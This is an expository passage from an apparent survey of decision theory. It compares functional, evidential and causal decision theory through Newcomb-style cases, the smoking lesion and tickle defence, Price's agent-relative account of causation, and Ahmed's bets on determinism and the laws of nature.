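According to FDT, she should take Left. Suppose she would pay $10 trillion to avoid burning to death. A rule of taking Left then costs her a hundred-billionth of a dollar on average, because an agent who follows it will almost never find a bomb. A rule of taking Right costs her $100 for certain. According to CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100 and live. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the option with the best one. FDT violates this principle, because she is certain that taking Left will kill her and that taking Right will cost her only $100.

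A defender can answer that the hitchhiker also violates Guaranteed Payoffs when she pays, since she is already safe in the city and certain that paying will do nothing but lose her $1,000. Appealing to the principle therefore begs the question against anyone who thinks she should pay. This reply is correct, but Bomb will make many people who accept that verdict on the hitchhiker doubt it.

The verdict on Bomb also depends on what the simulated agent saw, which the story doesn't specify. If she saw the same note, a rule of taking Right on reading it leads the predictor to plant the bomb. If she saw no note, the real agent could follow the rule "take Left unless I learn that the bomb is there". That rule nearly always saves her $100, and FDT would let her follow it and save her life by taking Right. Some defenders add that, for all she knows, she might be the simulation, and that choosing Left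 would then protect the real agent. But a causal theorist who was unsure whether she was the simulation, and who cared about the real agent, would have the same reason to choose Left. So the argument doesn't support FDT in particular, and it fails if she can tell that she is real.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee report he later published, Schwarz objects to FDT's verdict in a more ordinary case, where a man can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. According to FDT he should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusal in a similar case from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), in which paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. On those figures, an agent should refuse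 as long as the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a thousand of the people who would refuse. Any refuser who is threatened will knowingly lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove the other wrong from neutral premises.

His more surprising example concerns a son who is deciding whether to have children. The son is sure that children would make his life miserable, but he is glad to exist, and he thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT favoured childlessness, he would probably never have been born, so according to FDT he should have children. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* quotes a reply from Heighn, who defends FDT. Heighn says the comparison with CDT is unfair because the example assumes that the father follows FDT. A causal theorist whose father had followed CDT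 would probably not exist to enjoy his easier life. This answers the charge that people who follow FDT do worse, but the advice is still odd, because the son is supposed to make himself miserable for the sake of a birth that has already happened and that none of his decisions caused.

### When two things run the same function

FDT's advice depends on whether the predictor's forecast comes from the agent's decision function, and many forecasts don't. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and that a predictor bases its forecast on nationality. Nothing in this method resembles the agent's reasoning, so on the most natural reading of FDT the agent should take both boxes. MacAskill thinks the same is true of most ways of predicting people, and that FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes in most versions of the problem that motivated it.

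Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that a functional decision theorist could accept two-boxing in such cases. That seems a better answer than MacAskill allows, because it agrees with the test of binding commitments. A Scot who committed herself to two boxes would still be Scottish, so the predictor would still fill her box. Nationality is like the lesion in this respect. The drawback is that an agent who does not know how the predictor works will not know what to do, even if she knows exactly how often he is right.

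A harder problem is to say when two things run the same function. Suppose a foreign calculator puts a minus sign in front of a result exactly when ours does not. If the sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each sum, but if the convention there is reversed, it computes the same sums as ours. MacAskill argues that there are only two physical processes here, and that the function each one runs depends on how we choose to read its display. On most accounts of physical computation, one process also runs many functions at once. Some part of the American economy might happen to run the agent's decision function, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

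One reply is that the label does not matter, because anyone who knows the rule for converting one display into the other can work out what the second calculator shows by looking at the first. But this only tests whether one thing is evidence about another, and nationality passes that test too. To distinguish their theory from EDT, defenders of FDT need a relation that is stricter than evidence but doesn't depend on how someone chooses to read the symbols.

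### Supposing that a program returned something else

Even if the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's function, the agent has to suppose that the function returned an act that it does not return. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible a counterpossible. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek treats FDT's need for a theory of counterpossibles as a separate challenge from its strange verdicts.

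An example shows the difficulty. Let D be a deterministic program that reads a description of Newcomb's problem and, after a thousand steps, returns "one". The agent acts on what D returns, and the predictor has also run D. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent must suppose that D returned "two". But the program and its input determine the result, just as 6288 and 1048 determine their sum, and anyone can prove that D returns "one" by working through the thousand steps. The supposition therefore contradicts a provable fact, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. It follows that the opaque box would be empty, that it would hold a million and, as Schwarz remarks, that it would hold a round square.

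Supposing that the agent ran a different program, E, does not help. The predictor ran D, so replacing only the agent's copy would leave the forecast unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this alternative because the agent would also have to suppose that the predictor's copy of D behaved like E, which is the same impossibility.

They call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. An agent who is still deliberating is in a similar position, since she does not yet know what D returns. But the difficulty comes back if she finds out before she chooses. Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 has proved that she will take the $5. "If I take the $10, I will get nothing" is then true in standard logic, merely because its "if" clause is false. If she relies on that conditional, she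 will take the $5, as she had proved. The evidentialist who feared cosmic rays had much the same problem with probabilities.

FDT's formula avoids the explosion of consequences by using a graph. The agent treats D's output as a variable she can set, ignores whatever determines it, and recalculates only what the arrows from it lead to. An arrow runs from D to the forecast, and none runs from D to the laws of arithmetic. This gives sensible answers, but someone has to decide where the arrows go. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* describes the problem as working out which processes subjunctively depend on which. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Schwarz asks what happens to D's outputs in other decision problems when we suppose that its output in this one is different. If they change too, an agent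 could choose an act in this problem because a different act would bring a better result in another.

*A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata 2026) makes a more radical criticism. It argues that computational logical counterfactuals do not exist, so the search for the right ones is not a well-posed problem. Such a counterfactual supposes, for example, that a program returns something other than what it returns, and jessicata's definition assumes a consistent mathematical theory that can prove every true statement of the form "this program halts with this output". FDT's formula needs these counterfactuals, so on this view FDT is ill-defined. The criticism applies only to that formula, not to timeless or updateless decision theory or an evidential version of FDT. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* is more optimistic. It describes the problem as "mostly settled" apart from some mathematics,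 although a detailed theory had not been worked out.

In a parable from *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a customer sues a delivery robot for taking an hour when a shorter route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot objects that its program never chooses the shorter route, so any simulation in which it does is inaccurate. The court relies on the ordinary planning simulation, which leaves the robot out and lets the direction and speed of the launch be set freely. This works for pizza because the flight doesn't depend on why the robot chose the launch. In Newcomb's problem, however, the contents of the box depend on how the agent decides. FDT therefore needs a graph that omits whatever fixes her choice but keeps the connection between her choice and the forecast.

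The agent could also avoid impossible suppositions by treating her own policy as an unknown fact about the world and working out what each possible policy would be evidence for. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT that some of their colleagues hope for, though they say nobody has defined the conditional probabilities it needs once the agent's output is settled. While she is still uncertain which policy she has, ordinary probabilities are enough, and having a one-boxing policy is strong evidence that the box is full.

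An agent following this proposal is less likely than one following plain EDT to pay for good news. John, the kidnapped prisoner who could pay a dollar to make red lights less alarming, would keep his money, because the kidnappers torture half of the people with either policy. But some misleading correlations remain. If a lesion makes people more likely to have a policy of smoking, then having that policy is evidence of the lesion, and the agent should not smoke. The graph was meant to prevent this reasoning. The proposal therefore avoids impossible suppositions but gives up the verdict on smoking that was supposed to distinguish FDT from EDT.

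### A theory of commitment?

FDT and CDT may not compete, because FDT is about which commitments or dispositions to have and CDT is about which act to choose. Some of what FDT's defenders say fits this reading. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Soares discusses which algorithm does best when we put it in the place of the "thing-being-predicted". MacAskill points out that one can evaluate acts, characters or decision procedures, and finds it unclear which of these FDT is meant to evaluate. Schwarz thinks it sensible to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent, but he would build an agent that follows CDT, cares about others, and is perhaps too proud to give in to blackmail. Such an agent would cooperate with its twin and resist threats without a new decision theory.

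A causal theorist can also answer the engineer's question, but her answer differs from FDT. According to CDT, an agent who can rewrite her own decision rule should adopt one that takes one box if the predictor has not yet studied her, and still takes two if the predictor has already made its prediction. A functional decision theorist takes one box in both situations. Schwarz's son could never have made a commitment that affected his own birth, so if FDT is a theory of commitment, it includes commitments that the agent did not make and that could not have caused anything if he had.

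A useful question is whether an agent who carries out a commitment is better off than if she had never made it. David Gauthier, whom Yudkowsky and Soares list among their forerunners, argued that a person should carry out a plan if the answer is yes. An updateless agent honours the commitment in every row below, assuming in Bomb that the simulated agent saw the note. The last column assumes that the predictor, driver or scanner would have predicted her correctly.

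| Case | What she does | What she ends up with | Without the disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin puzzle | Drinks | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | Nothing |
| Hitchhiker, in the city | Pays | Her life, less $1,000 | Death |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging, tails | Pays | A loss of $100 | Nothing lost |
| Bomb | Takes Left | Death by fire | A loss of $100 |

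The first three acts pass Gauthier's test and the last two fail it, which matches many people's reactions. The test still departs from CDT, because it supports drinking the toxin even though doing so does nothing for the agent by that point. It also departs from FDT, because its result depends on how the coin landed and where the bomb is.

The commitment reading does not remove the conflict. An agent facing the boxes in Bomb must still choose one, and "Left" and "Right" are incompatible answers. Yudkowsky and Soares get from the value of a commitment to an answer by relying on the principle that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. A causal theorist rejects this principle because making a commitment can bring about a rescue, but keeping it cannot. The principle is attractive when the agent has already received the benefit of the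 commitment, as the hitchhiker has, but much harder to accept when she knows that she never will.

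## Whether your own act can be evidence for you

Evidential and causal decision theory (EDT and CDT) can give different advice only if an agent's act gives her evidence about something it does not influence. In Newcomb's problem, an onlooker who sees the agent take only one box can infer that it holds a million dollars. But the agent knows things about herself that the onlooker does not, and she is the one making the choice. Several philosophers have argued, for one or the other of these reasons, that her act gives her no new evidence about the past. If they are right, the two theories disagree less often than they seem to, and perhaps never.

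### The smoking lesion

Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smokers then get cancer more often than other people, although smoking does not cause it. Statisticians call this confounding. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) uses this case as a running example because philosophers largely agree about what to do in it.

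Some numbers will help. Suppose that the lesion promotes smoking only by causing an urge to smoke, and that people enjoy smoking equally whether or not they have the urge. Half of a population of 1,000 have the lesion:

| | People | With the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge and smoke | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Feel the urge and abstain | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Feel no urge and smoke | 100 | 10 (10%) |
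| Feel no urge and abstain | 400 | 40 (10%) |

Whether or not they smoke, 60% of people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 10% of people without it. The lesion is present in 370 of the 500 smokers and 130 of the 500 abstainers, so 47% of smokers get cancer and 23% of abstainers do.

An agent called Susan values smoking at 10 and cancer at −100. If she takes her conditional credences straight from these rates, the news values are:

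- Smoking: 10 − 0.47 × 100 = −37
- Abstaining: −0.23 × 100 = −23

This naive version of EDT implies that she should abstain. Almost everyone thinks this is wrong, because abstaining would deprive her of a pleasure without removing the lesion. A causal theorist uses the overall cancer rate of 35% for both options, so smoking is worth −25 and abstaining −35. On average, smokers are worse off than abstainers by 14, but people would be better off by 10 if everyone smoked than if no one did.

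### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that an evidentialist need not abstain. The rates describe the whole population, but Susan knows something more specific, namely whether she feels the urge. If she does, she is 90% likely to have the lesion and 55% likely to get cancer, whether she smokes or not. If she doesn't, the figures are 10% and 15%, again whether she smokes or not. Her news values are therefore:

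| | Smoking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| She feels the urge | −45 | −55 |
| She feels no urge | −5 | −15 |

Smoking is now ahead by 10 in either case, just as it is for a causal theorist. The urge screens off the act, which means that once Susan knows about the urge, her act gives her no further evidence about the lesion. If she feels the urge, she already has evidence of the lesion, and abstaining does not weaken it. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, because the urge is like a tickle that she can feel.

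The defence helps EDT less than it seems to. Neal (2026) reports in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that Ahmed thinks someone who can feel the tickle is not in a real smoking lesion problem, since the case no longer separates the two theories. A common cause also need not produce anything as noticeable as an urge. Eells therefore claimed more generally that a common cause can influence a rational person's act only through her beliefs and desires, so if she knows those, she does not need to feel a tickle.

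Paul Horwich objected that she might know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. For example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she may doubt that she chooses by maximizing expected utility. She would then learn something from her choice about how she decides, and perhaps about whatever made her decide that way. Lewis granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge could never face a Newcomb problem, but objected that decision theory should also advise people who know themselves less well.

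### Whether the defence leads to two boxes

Newcomb's problem has no urge for the agent to notice, since everyone involved wants money. Eells proposed that a "metatickle", a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires, could take the place of such an urge. If the predictor's forecast and her choice are connected only through those beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, then her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast. Her credence that the million is there will be the same whichever option she considers, so an evidentialist should take both boxes for the extra $1,000.

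But her beliefs change as she deliberates, so it matters which beliefs she needs to know. Jeffrey's answer was the beliefs she has at the end of deliberation. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes an objection by Brian Skyrms, who showed that deliberation might not end where Jeffrey expected.

The objection is easiest to follow with a quantity we can call the gap. This is the agent's credence that the million is there given that she takes one box, minus her credence that it is there given that she takes two. The news values then differ by

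V(one box) − V(two boxes) = gap × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

One-boxing is ahead as long as the gap is more than 0.1 percentage points, which is equivalent to the predictor being more than 50.05% accurate. Skyrms assumes that the agent leans towards whichever option is ahead, and that the gap closes as she becomes certain of either choice. Suppose she starts undecided, with a gap of 80 points. One-boxing is ahead by $799,000, so she leans towards it. As she grows more confident that she will one-box, the gap narrows, and she stops when it reaches 0.1 points, where the options are worth the same. If she became any more confident, two-boxing would move ahead and she would lean back. She therefore ends up almost certain that she will take one box, but with neither option ruled out, whereas CDT rules out one-boxing. Only an agent who starts out nearly certain of two-boxing will settle on it.

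Eells answered by modeling the agent as impatient to decide. Huttegger thinks this amounts to a new decision theory, because the agent's impatience affects what she chooses even though it isn't among her preferences.

Huttegger instead denies that she should stop thinking when the options tie. The gap reflects how much she still has to learn about her own attitudes, and she may have more to learn even when she is nearly sure what she will do. In his model, the gap and her confidence in each option therefore vary separately, and the gap keeps narrowing as she thinks. She may lean towards one box at first, but she continues to examine herself when the gap reaches 0.1 points and the options tie. By the time the gap has fallen to 0.05 points, two-boxing is ahead by $500, so she leans towards two boxes and does not switch back.

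This depends on the gap closing, or nearly closing. Huttegger says it may stay open if the agent believes the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. Introspection then cannot give her everything the predictor used. In Huttegger's terms, such an agent does not regard herself as acting with "integrity", because she thinks something other than her credences, utilities and the decision rule she accepts affects her choice. He finds her position uncomfortable but not irrational.

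However, this exceptional agent looks much like the one in the usual story. She is 99% confident that the predictor is right, whichever option she takes, and she is supposed to be that confident when she chooses, after any introspection. If her gap had closed, her average confidence in the prediction would be only 50%. Huttegger's model therefore supports Lewis's concession that people with full self-knowledge don't face Newcomb problems, but it doesn't show that EDT recommends two boxes to people who do face them. It also isn't odd to think that someone else could predict us better than we can predict ourselves, as old friends sometimes do.

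### From the lesion to the predictor

Even if the tickle defence does not settle Newcomb's problem, agreement about smoking might help. Neal, a statistician, uses four cases to try to extend that agreement to two-boxing, and asks a one-boxer to say where she begins to disagree with CDT.

| Case | What makes the act a bad sign | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion affects desire | The lesion causes an urge to smoke | Smoke | Smoke, if the agent knows of her urge |
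| Lesion affects decision rule | The lesion inclines people to reason as causal theorists do | Smoke | Abstain |
| Impersonal Newcomb problem | The agent probably chooses as most people do | Two boxes | One box |
| Standard Newcomb problem | The agent probably chooses as people like her do | Two boxes | One box |

The last column gives Neal's own reading of EDT, which he offers tentatively.

In the story about decision rules, everyone knows smoking is harmless, because researchers assigned people at random to smoke or abstain and found no difference in their cancer rates. Everyone also wants to smoke, and interviews show that smokers and abstainers have the same beliefs and desires, so the lesion must affect how people reason from those beliefs and desires to a choice. No urge gives the agent earlier evidence of the lesion, so deciding to smoke should make her expect cancer. Neal thinks she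 should smoke anyway.

Eells and Ahmed considered such a lesion and dismissed it. Eells thought that a common cause could not affect a rational person's choice of decision rule. Neal replies that people can try hard to be rational and still get decision theory wrong for decades, as the debate over Newcomb's problem shows. Ahmed objected that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation. CDT and EDT give those people the same advice, so the lesion could not be making them smoke by affecting their choice between the theories. Neal answers by stipulating that everybody has heard of the correlation.

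An evidentialist could also reply that her decision rule is a kind of tickle. If she knows that she follows EDT, she already has the good news about the lesion, and smoking would not change that. But then under EDT she should smoke, which is what people with the lesion tend to do. The case works as Neal intends only for someone who is unsure how she will reason, like the agent in Horwich's objection.

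In the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes one forecast for everybody and fills the opaque boxes only if most people in the population would take one box. Suppose the agent learns that the majority is 80%, but not which choice the majority makes. She thinks both are equally likely and regards herself as typical. By Bayes' theorem, her credence that the million is there, given that she takes one box, is

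(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

One-boxing therefore has a news value of $800,000, and two-boxing $201,000. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so every two-boxer leaves with exactly $1,000 more than every one-boxer. This makes one-boxing harder to defend than in the original story, even though the evidential calculation has the same form.

For the standard problem, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The predictor sorts people by something like their church, their library books or their bowling scores, and is right 80% of the time. The agent does not know which facts he uses or how they relate to her choice. Neal thinks that if she knew the connections, she would see that she should take both boxes, just as she sees that she should smoke. Since this is true whatever the connections are, she should take both boxes even without knowing them.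 Neal makes an exception for a predictor who simulates people's thoughts in detail, because a causal theorist who might be the simulation could take one box.

Neal suggests focusing the debate on the case where the lesion affects decision rules, because it is simpler than either Newcomb problem and he thinks it is the first case where EDT departs from CDT. An evidentialist can accept this suggestion and keep her position. She says that Susan should smoke because Susan knows about her urge, and this reason is missing from the later cases. Neal suspects that the tickle defence is an afterthought, and that people approve of smoking because it is harmless. He is probably right about most people, who give their verdict without asking what Susan can feel, but an evidentialist can reply that their reasons are mistaken.

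Neal also argues that an evidentialist would pay for a test for the lesion and then smoke whatever the result, which he calls "clearly irrational". Whether she would pay depends on what wanting the test indicates about her chance of having the lesion. Suppose smokers and abstainers have the same cancer rates as before, 47% and 23%, so abstaining is worth −23. If people who want the test are as likely to be free of the lesion as abstainers are, testing and then smoking is worth 10 − 23 = −13, and she will pay for the test. If wanting the test is no evidence either way, testing and then smoking is worth 10 − 35 = −25, and she will abstain without testing.

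### Whether a free agent can predict herself

Isaac Levi denied what everyone so far has assumed, that an agent can have credences about what she is going to do. He held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that a person cannot regard herself as free to choose an act while also estimating how likely she is to perform it. On this view, she can't say that she will probably take one box while she is still deciding, although an observer can.

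If Levi is right, EDT cannot be applied. The conditional credence P(K | A) is P(K and A) divided by P(A), and P(A) is the agent's credence that she will perform the act. Without P(A), the conditional credences in Jeffrey's formula are undefined. Levi also rejected Joyce's version of CDT because it allows the agent to have credences about her own acts.

Levi's view that deliberation crowds out prediction is most plausible when the agent is certain what she will do. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) treats full belief as absolute certainty, which rules out the alternative as a serious possibility. If an agent were certain in this sense that she would take one box, two-boxing would no longer be an option for her, and she would have nothing to decide. It is less clear why she could not be 60% confident that she will take one box and still deliberate.

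One argument against having credences about your own acts comes from measuring credences by bets. Suppose a woman thinks she is 30% likely to order tea, and we offer her $100 if she does. She will now order tea, so the bet has changed the credence we wanted to measure. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), Joyce argues that the fault lies in this way of measuring belief. She could have had a credence before the bet changed it, just as a liquid has a temperature before a thermometer warms it. Joyce adds that CDT does not need credences about acts anyway. Its basic formula uses only P(K), but Joyce's own treatment of Death in Damascus uses the man's credences about riding and staying, which settle as he deliberates.

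Jeffrey later raised a related worry that people in Newcomb problems know too much about their own acts to choose freely. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, answers with a principle of evidential autonomy. If a deliberating agent regards herself as free, her beliefs about what she will do need not match the evidence she had beforehand. Even if 95% of people with her background take both boxes, she need not be 95% confident that she will. If she decides on one box, she can become confident that she will take it, and that confidence is itself good evidence because such beliefs help make themselves true. She should still respect her total evidence, which now includes these beliefs.

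Joyce's principle allows the agent's credence in her own act to depart from the evidence, but her credence in the million given that act must still come from the predictor's record. She can therefore regard herself as free and one-boxing as a sign of the million, so Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and real counterexamples to EDT. An evidentialist will accept that they are real decisions and take one box.

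### Causation from the agent's standpoint

Huw Price thinks that the special position of a deliberating agent helps the evidentialist instead, and that it also explains what causation is. He approaches this through cases in which someone has news of a chance event that has not happened yet. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), Price describes a free bet on a fair coin:

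| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |

Going by the chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. But a trustworthy source with a crystal ball reveals that on 99% of the future occasions when the agent bets, the coin lands tails. Given that information, a bet on heads is worth $1 and a bet on tails $49.50. Lewis held that a person's credence should normally match the known chance, but he made an exception for people with such news from the future. So on Lewis's own view, she should bet on tails.

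Suppose she may also decline to bet, and that if she does, she learns nothing about the coin from the crystal ball. Her evidence for tails is then conditional on an act, and Lewis's version of CDT does not let an agent weight states by their probability given her act. Price argues that the theory therefore recommends heads again. The bet is free, so nobody would decline it, and it would be strange if adding that option changed which bet was better. Lewis set such cases aside as more problematic than Newcomb's.

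A causal theorist can answer this example if the agent has a credence, b, that she will bet at all. Her unconditional credence in tails is then 0.99b + 0.5(1 − b), and tails is the better bet when this is more than two-thirds, so b must be above about 34%. Since the bet is free, she can be almost certain that she will take it, so CDT also favours tails. This calculation treats how the coin lands, and not only its chance, as unaffected by her act. Anyone who agrees with Levi cannot give this answer, because it requires the agent to have a credence about her own act.

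It also does not help with Price's other example, which is closer to Newcomb's problem. A fair coin tossed at midnight determines whether the opaque box will hold a million, and the crystal ball shows that 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers will get the million. A causal theorist will still take both boxes. Price would take one, and he thinks Lewis should too if news from the future matters more than chance.

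Price bases his explanation on a comparison between causation and chance. Lewis thought that nothing deserves the name "chance" unless knowing it could guide a rational person's credences. Price similarly thinks that nothing deserves the name "causation" unless knowing about it could guide a rational person's decisions. On his proposal, B depends causally on A if an expert advising the agent would give B a different probability on the supposition that she brings A about. The expert must judge this from the agent's standpoint, from which her act looks like a fresh start rather than the product of earlier causes. Frank Ramsey called a person's present action an "ultimate contingency" in this sense.

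In Price's practical test, a correlation counts from this standpoint if it would survive when a random device chose the act. If a coin toss decided who smoked, smokers would be no more likely than abstainers to have the lesion, so Susan should smoke. If the predictor is a seer who can foresee even choices made by coin toss, people the coin assigned to one box would still find the million. By Price's definition, their one-boxing then causes the earlier prediction, and EDT and CDT both recommend one box. A predictor who relied on psychology or bowling scores would predict the coin's choices no better than chance, so both theories would recommend two boxes.

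This sorts the cases neatly, but a random choice is not always a good stand-in for the agent's own. Neal's lesion affects how people reason, so it would not affect a coin toss. An agent who treats her decision as if a coin had made it ignores a connection she has good reason to believe in. Price would say that a deliberating agent is entitled to ignore it. Huttegger is more cautious. He thinks an agent's act stops being evidence about the past only if her own reasons fully account for the act.

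Causal theorists also object to the redefinition. They can say that a choice made today does not cause a prediction made yesterday, even if it would be useful to decision theorists to say it did. Price says that anyone who prefers the ordinary sense of "cause" may keep it, but must then accept that the rational choice sometimes doesn't depend on what the choice causes. Causal theorists reject that alternative too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bales and Gallow both argue that CDT can handle foreknowledge without Price's proposal. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* argues more broadly that such cases pose no new threat to CDT.

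If Price is right, though, the two readings of "means" describe the same relation. Saying that an act would help bring about an end would amount to saying that it is good evidence for the end from the agent's own standpoint. One-boxers and two-boxers would then disagree mostly about how the predictor works, and they could resolve this by asking whether he can foresee a coin toss. This conclusion depends on whether an agent may treat her act as a fresh start, which is harder if she believes that the past and the laws of nature have already determined what she will do.

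## What an act leaves fixed if the world is governed by laws

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should hold fixed whatever her choice does not influence and ask what would happen if she acted differently. She influences neither the past nor the laws of nature. But if determinism is true, the state of the world at any one time and the laws together determine everything else that happens, including what she does. She therefore cannot hold both the past and the laws fixed while supposing that she acts differently.

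In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) illustrates the difficulty with the example of a blink. Suppose determinism is true and a woman did not blink a moment ago. It seems that if she had blinked, the distant past and the laws would still have been the same. But together they entail that she did not blink, so if she had blinked, she would not have blinked. Dorr knows of nobody who accepts this conclusion. The usual way to avoid it is to deny that the past and the laws would both have been the same, and CDT's advice can depend on which of the two we say would have been different.

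### Lewis's small miracle

Lewis held the past fixed until shortly before the act and let the laws vary. On his account, the nearest possible worlds in which the woman blinks match ours exactly until shortly before the blink. Then a small miracle happens, probably inside her head. It is a miracle only by our standards, because it breaks one of our laws that does not hold in the world where it happens. Everything afterwards follows our laws again, and she blinks.

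Lewis did not think people can break the laws of nature. If a person who didn't blink had blinked, an earlier event would have broken a law, but the blink would not have caused that event. This makes Lewis a compatibilist, someone who thinks a person can be free to act otherwise even if the past and the laws determine that they won't.

The account suits causal theorists. If a two-boxer had taken one box instead, a few of her neurons would have fired differently, but the prediction and the money in the boxes would have been the same. She would therefore have received $1,000 less, even in a deterministic world.

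### A bet on the past

Arif Ahmed devised a bet in which the same reasoning leads to a certain loss. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* uses a version in which an agent who is certain of determinism must either raise her arm or leave it down. P is the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws, necessitates that she will not raise it.

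| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| She leaves it down | $1 | −$10 |

She has no influence on P, which concerns only yesterday and the actual laws. (The word "actual" means that an imagined miracle would not change whether P is true.) If p is her credence in P, the causal expected utilities are:

- Raising her arm: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Leaving it down: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

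Raising her arm comes out $9 better than leaving it down, whatever p is, so CDT favours it, and more deliberation won't change that. But if she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1, while if she leaves it down, P is true and she gains $1. She knows all this beforehand, so evidential decision theory (EDT) favours leaving it down. Kment, who is not an evidentialist, agrees that she should leave it down.

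Weirich gives the causal theorist's reply: if P is false, the agent loses $1 by raising her arm, but she would have lost $10 by leaving it down. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty says much the same. The reply is weaker in this bet, because nobody can win or lose $10 unless something breaks a law. In Newcomb's Problem, the predictor usually is assumed to make some mistakes, so a few two-boxers do leave with $1,001,000 and a few one-boxers leave with nothing.

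### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's second bet is simpler. A scientist called Alice is 90% confident that L, a deterministic system of laws, is true. She must affirm L or deny it, and she cares only about speaking the truth, which is worth 1 to her. Her act is no evidence about L, so according to EDT affirming has an expected value of 0.9 and denying 0.1. Surely she should affirm L.

With Lewis's miracles, CDT gives the opposite advice. Suppose that she thinks she is equally likely to affirm L or deny it, and that if L is false, it would be false whatever she said:

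| Possibility | Credence | Value of affirming | Value of denying |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she will affirm it | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| L is true and she will deny it | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| L is false | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, she could have denied L only after a miracle, which would have made L false and her denial true. In the second, she could have affirmed L only after a miracle, which would have made her affirmation false. Affirming is therefore worth 0.45 and denying 0.55. Denying remains worth 0.1 more than affirming, however likely she thinks she is to deny L.

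Dorr describes a physicist, Frank, who has devoted his career to such a theory and wants above all for it to be true. On Lewis's account, Frank need never regret anything, because if he had acted differently, his theory would have been false. The account even gives him a reason to buy ten lottery tickets when he goes out, if that is what he usually does.

### Keeping the laws and changing the past

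Dorr, like Jeremy Goodman, therefore holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary. If Alice had denied L, L would still have been true, and the universe would have been slightly different all the way back. Lewis doubted that such differences could stay small, because small differences tend to grow. Dorr answers that in our best deterministic theories, two histories that start close enough together stay as similar as we like for any finite time. The past would have differed in the exact positions of particles, say, but not in who won a war or what a predictor put in a box.

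This gives the right advice in both of Ahmed's bets. Alice affirms L. If the agent who leaves her arm down had raised it, her past would have been different, so P would have been false and she would have lost $1. In Newcomb's problem the agent still takes both boxes. Dorr accepts that an act can fail to cause a difference in the past even though the past would have been different without it.

Kment responds with a second bet that has the same payoffs. Its proposition, Q, is that the laws of nature, whatever they are, together with the state the universe was actually in at noon yesterday, necessitate that she will not raise her arm. Q refers to the actual past, whereas P referred to the actual laws. On Dorr's view, the laws would be the same whatever she did. Which state was the actual one does not change either, so she must treat Q as fixed, and she raises her arm and loses $1 again.

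*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) makes the same point with the example of a scientist who is almost certain that the universe was once in an exact state, H. On Dorr's view, if she had denied H, the past would have been different and H might have been false, so she is permitted to bet against her evidence. Dorr can reply that hardly anyone cares about the exact positions of particles in the distant past, whereas people spend their lives looking for laws. That is a good reason to prefer his account of ordinary speech, but decision theorists who rely on Newcomb's problem can hardly dismiss a case for being far-fetched.

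### A proof that something has to go

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) shows that these failures have a common source. EDT and the standard versions of CDT are among the many theories on which an option's value is its average outcome on the supposition that the agent chooses it. They differ only in their accounts of supposition. Elga proves that no such theory can give causal theorists what they want about both the past and the laws.

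Let D be a deterministic theory that an agent thinks is probably true. Let H now be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand today. She might face either of two decisions:

1. Raising her hand counts as endorsing D and not raising it counts as denying D. She wants only to be right.
2. She gets a large prize if H is true, and a small bonus if she does not raise her hand.

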